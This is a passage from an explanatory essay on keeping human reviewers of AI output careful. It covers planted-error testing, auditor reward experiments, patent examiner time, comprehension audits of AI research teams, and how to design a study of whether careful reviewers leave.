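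Scores on these seeds predict performance on real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million seeded images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of those tests. Their odds of finding it were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in their seed score.

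It takes many seeds to tell one screener from another. Statisticians call the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to luck, the reliability of the scores. Buser and colleagues calculated that a reliability of 0.7 required 125 seeds per screener on average, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. Their figures fit a simple formula for the reliability R after n seeds:

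R = n / (n + m), where m is about 53.

A screener sees thousands of bags a year, but a code reviewer may see only 300 changes. If the bank seeded 3% of them, each reviewer would see nine seeds a year and need about 14 years to reach 125. With m at 53, a score based on nine seeds has a reliability of only 0.15, so if the bank fired people for low scores, most of them would have scored low by chance.

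The bank would need far fewer seeds if its reviewers differed more from one another than the screeners did. If half of them caught 80% of errors and half caught 20%, m would be about two, and nine seeds would give a reliability above 0.8. Seeding can therefore identify people who hardly check, but it is a poor way to rank people who all check fairly well. It works better for insurance reviewers and people who rate AI answers than for programmers, who handle far fewer items.

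Checkers can also learn to recognize the seeds. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had got used to the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some images look artificial. In earlier research, screeners thought about a third of the images did. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. A software company would need a steady supply of new, believable errors and would have to make certain it removed every one before release.

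A company that scores checkers on how many planted errors they catch should also count their false alarms. The airport's data did not allow this, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

Blind re-review doesn't require artificial errors, but it works best when real errors are common. The repeat readings in Gujarat were a similar check. If 29% of an auditor's reports are false and engineers recheck nine of them, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. At the bank, suppose 1% of changes contain an error and a second reviewer, who never misses one, rechecks 60 of the 300 changes that each person reviews in a year. A quick reviewer who catches 20% of errors still has a 62% chance of no missed errors being found, compared with 89% for a careful one who catches 80%. The bank would repeat a fifth of its reviews and learn little about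 either person, but it could pool the results to estimate how many errors the whole team misses.

### Reward checks that find nothing

Measuring the catch rate doesn't help a checker whose supervisor resents every investigation that finds no error. Organizations could instead reward reasonable checks whatever they find. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* describes three experiments in which Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer tested this approach.

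In the first, 112 practising auditors played the auditor from the earlier example, whose extra tests on a client's equipment figures found nothing wrong. Half then read that their manager had rated this work as exceeding expectations, and the other half read that it had only met them. Next, they all examined the client's sales, which had grown 9% even though figures such as the number of customers had fallen. According to NC State, the auditors rewarded with the higher rating were less likely to act on this warning sign. They seemed to think they had been lucky and decided to "quit while they were ahead".

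An earlier version of the paper, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, gives more detail and reports a weaker result. Rewarded and unrewarded auditors were about equally sceptical overall. They differed most clearly when the warning sign was severe, with customer numbers and similar figures down 41%. Then 70% of the unrewarded auditors wanted more work done, compared with 44% of the rewarded ones. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so chance could explain the gap. The rewarded auditors had noticed the discrepancy, so the reward apparently affected their willingness to object rather than their ability to see the problem.

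The second experiment suggests that auditors learn this caution at work, because its 36 professionals reacted as before, while its 52 graduate students followed up more often after a reward. In the third experiment, half of the 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported reasonable checks that found nothing, and this increased their investigation of warning signs more strongly.

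The evidence for consistent rewards therefore comes from students, who had not yet learned to distrust them. There is weak evidence that such rewards would work on professionals too. Among the auditors in the first experiment who received no reward, those whose own managers tended to reward such checks rated their motivation to be sceptical at 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the others. But auditors who were already more motivated may have found managers who reward checking.

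Rewards of this kind cost little money but are hard to keep up, because supervisors answer to supervisors of their own. In a survey of 127 auditors, most of whom had evaluated subordinates, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* found that people gave better ratings to reasonable checks that turned up nothing if they expected their own superiors to approve. A bank that wants its team leaders to praise such checks would have to start with the people who rate the team leaders. It would also have to avoid rewarding pointless checks, for example by having someone judge the decision to investigate from what the reviewer knew beforehand, with the result removed from the file.

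### Allow more time

If a throughput target drives careful people out, an employer can relax it. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects staff who check AI output, but economists have estimated what relaxing the target would cost and save at the US patent office. Examiners there get less time per application after each promotion, and then grant more patents.

Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the office was right to be quick. Few patents ever matter commercially, so it might be cheaper to let courts examine those few closely. Lemley had to guess the important numbers. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated them from 3.9 million applications and reached the opposite conclusion. They calculated that doubling examination time would reduce the number of patents granted by 27%, with these yearly effects:

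| Effect of doubling examination time | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Extra staff costs | −660 |
| Fewer patent lawsuits | +491 |
| Fewer challenges before the patent office's own appeal board | +112 |
| Lower attorney fees for applicants | +301 |
| Net saving | +244 |

The net saving depends on lower attorney fees, which Frakes and Wasserman expect because applicants would need fewer rounds of argument with a better-prepared examiner. Without the lower fees, the benefits are $603 million, less than the cost. However, the table leaves out the harm that invalid patents do by raising prices and blocking competitors.

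A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, calls these the most evidence-based estimates so far but questions several assumptions. The office may not be able to hire that many more examiners of similar quality. The $660 million also looks low compared with a patent budget of nearly $3 billion, and the effects of examiners losing time after a promotion may not predict the effects of giving every examiner more time.

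An actual increase in examiners' time gives this last point some support. In February 2010 the US patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) examined the effect on "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. After the change, the European Patent Office more often agreed that these inventions deserved a patent. The extra time made no difference to patents on active ingredients, which are easier to assess and so probably needed it less.

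Giving checkers more time only for the cases that need it costs far less than giving everyone more time. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving patent examiners 50% more time to review secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year and save $32.2 million in litigation. The savings could plausibly range from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so reduced litigation alone might not cover the cost. Patients would also benefit from getting cheaper generic drugs sooner, but lower profits might discourage companies from developing new drugs.

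Giving people more time to check only helps if they use it to check. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found that patent examiners were issuing cut-and-paste rejections, and concluded that the patent office can't simply give them more time and hope for more thorough work. More time per review also means a longer queue if the employer's budget is fixed, as The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017) acknowledges.

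If the bank's hundred reviewers spend 3,000 hours a week checking 6,000 changes, doubling the time for every change would take another hundred reviewers. Doubling it only for the riskiest tenth would take ten more. The extra time helps careful reviewers meet a minimum target, but if managers still rank people by output, someone who needs the full hour will look worse than someone who finishes in a minute.

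### Test whether people understand the work

Organizations can also ask people to explain what they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposed this for companies that use AI to build the next generation of AI.

In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it without telling the team. They call the team to a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram. For up to about ninety minutes, the people responsible explain how the work was designed, why they made particular choices and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one person must understand each important part, but nobody has to explain everything. The auditors don't expect anyone to explain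 why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the field knows.

A team that fails has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until it can show that it understands the work. If failures repeat, the whole unit loses its permission to release. Individuals face no discipline and can appeal, because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

This would mean that a quick approval could delay a release. At the bank, the one-minute reviewer could not explain how the new code treats a negative balance, so the release would wait until somebody could. The fifty-minute reviewer would become the person who gets the team through its audits. However, since only one person needs to understand the code, a team might rely on her for every audit and let the others keep approving at a glance.

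Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing a random sample of a company's work rather than all of it. If a tenth of the work would fail an audit, 22 randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. They estimate that a trial of that size would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is about 45 hours of an expert's time per audit, which a leading AI company could spare more easily than an ordinary software team.

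No company is known to have tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the grading rules need refinement. Their two worked examples are fictional. An audit tests whether people understand the work, but someone who understands a change well can still overlook an error or decide not to mention it. Auditors whom the AI company chooses and pays will face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat. Bodkin and colleagues therefore consider the strongest safeguard to be mandatory audits by auditors whom the company can't select.

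### A test of who stays

An organization should find out whether it is losing careful people before it pays to keep them. It could run the study outlined earlier on its own staff. For a year, it would plant errors in the AI output that reviewers check and score each reviewer on catching them. It would then compare departures and promotions among high and low scorers.

The bank should compare people who do similar work, because turnover can differ between roles. Suppose it has 100 careful reviewers and 100 quick ones. Its payments team, where the work is exhausting, has 80 of the careful reviewers and 20 of the quick ones, and its website team has the rest. Each year 30% of the payments team and 10% of the website team leave, and within each team careful and quick reviewers leave at the same rate. Overall, 26% of careful reviewers leave, compared with 14% of quick ones. This gap of 12 percentage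 points arises only because more of the careful reviewers work on the payments team.

To account for workload, the bank should compare people it assigned similar amounts of work, not people who completed similar numbers of reviews. If careful reviewers leave because their output looks low, comparing only people with equal output would hide the effect the bank is looking for.

The earlier estimate of about 250 careful and 250 quick reviewers was for annual retention rates of 75% and 85%, a gap of ten percentage points. For any two rates, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap within a year is roughly

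n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two retention rates, and 7.85 comes from accepting the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If the bank replaces everyone who leaves and tests the replacements, it could follow 100 reviewers for five years instead of 500 for one.

That assumes the bank knows who is careful. If its scores are imperfect, it will put some careful people in the quick group and some quick people in the careful group, which makes the gap look smaller. The table shows how much this matters if careful reviewers catch 60% of errors, quick ones catch 40%, and the bank divides them at 50%.

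| Seeds per reviewer | Reviewers in the wrong group | Gap the bank would see | Years needed with 100 reviewers | Years needed with 500 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 10 points | 5 | 1 |
| 60 | 6% | 8.8 points | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 19% | 6.3 points | 12.7 | 2.5 |

These figures are for the years of follow-up after the seeding. Comparing people within teams lengthens the follow-up, because few teams have equal numbers of high and low scorers. A team of eight high scorers and two low scorers gives the study about as much information as an evenly divided team of six or seven. Promotions are rarer than departures, so they take longer to study. If 10% of quick reviewers and 5% of careful ones are promoted each year, the bank would need about 860 reviewer-years of data to detect the difference, even if its scores measured carefulness perfectly. It should also count promotions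 out of reviewing separately from resignations, since both remove people from the pool of checkers but for opposite reasons.

A bank with 100 reviewers would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the ten-point gap from one year's departures. Even if equal numbers of careful and quick reviewers left that year, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 16 points in either direction. Small companies would have to pool their records to learn anything, and finding no difference after a year wouldn't show that a company's careful reviewers are content.
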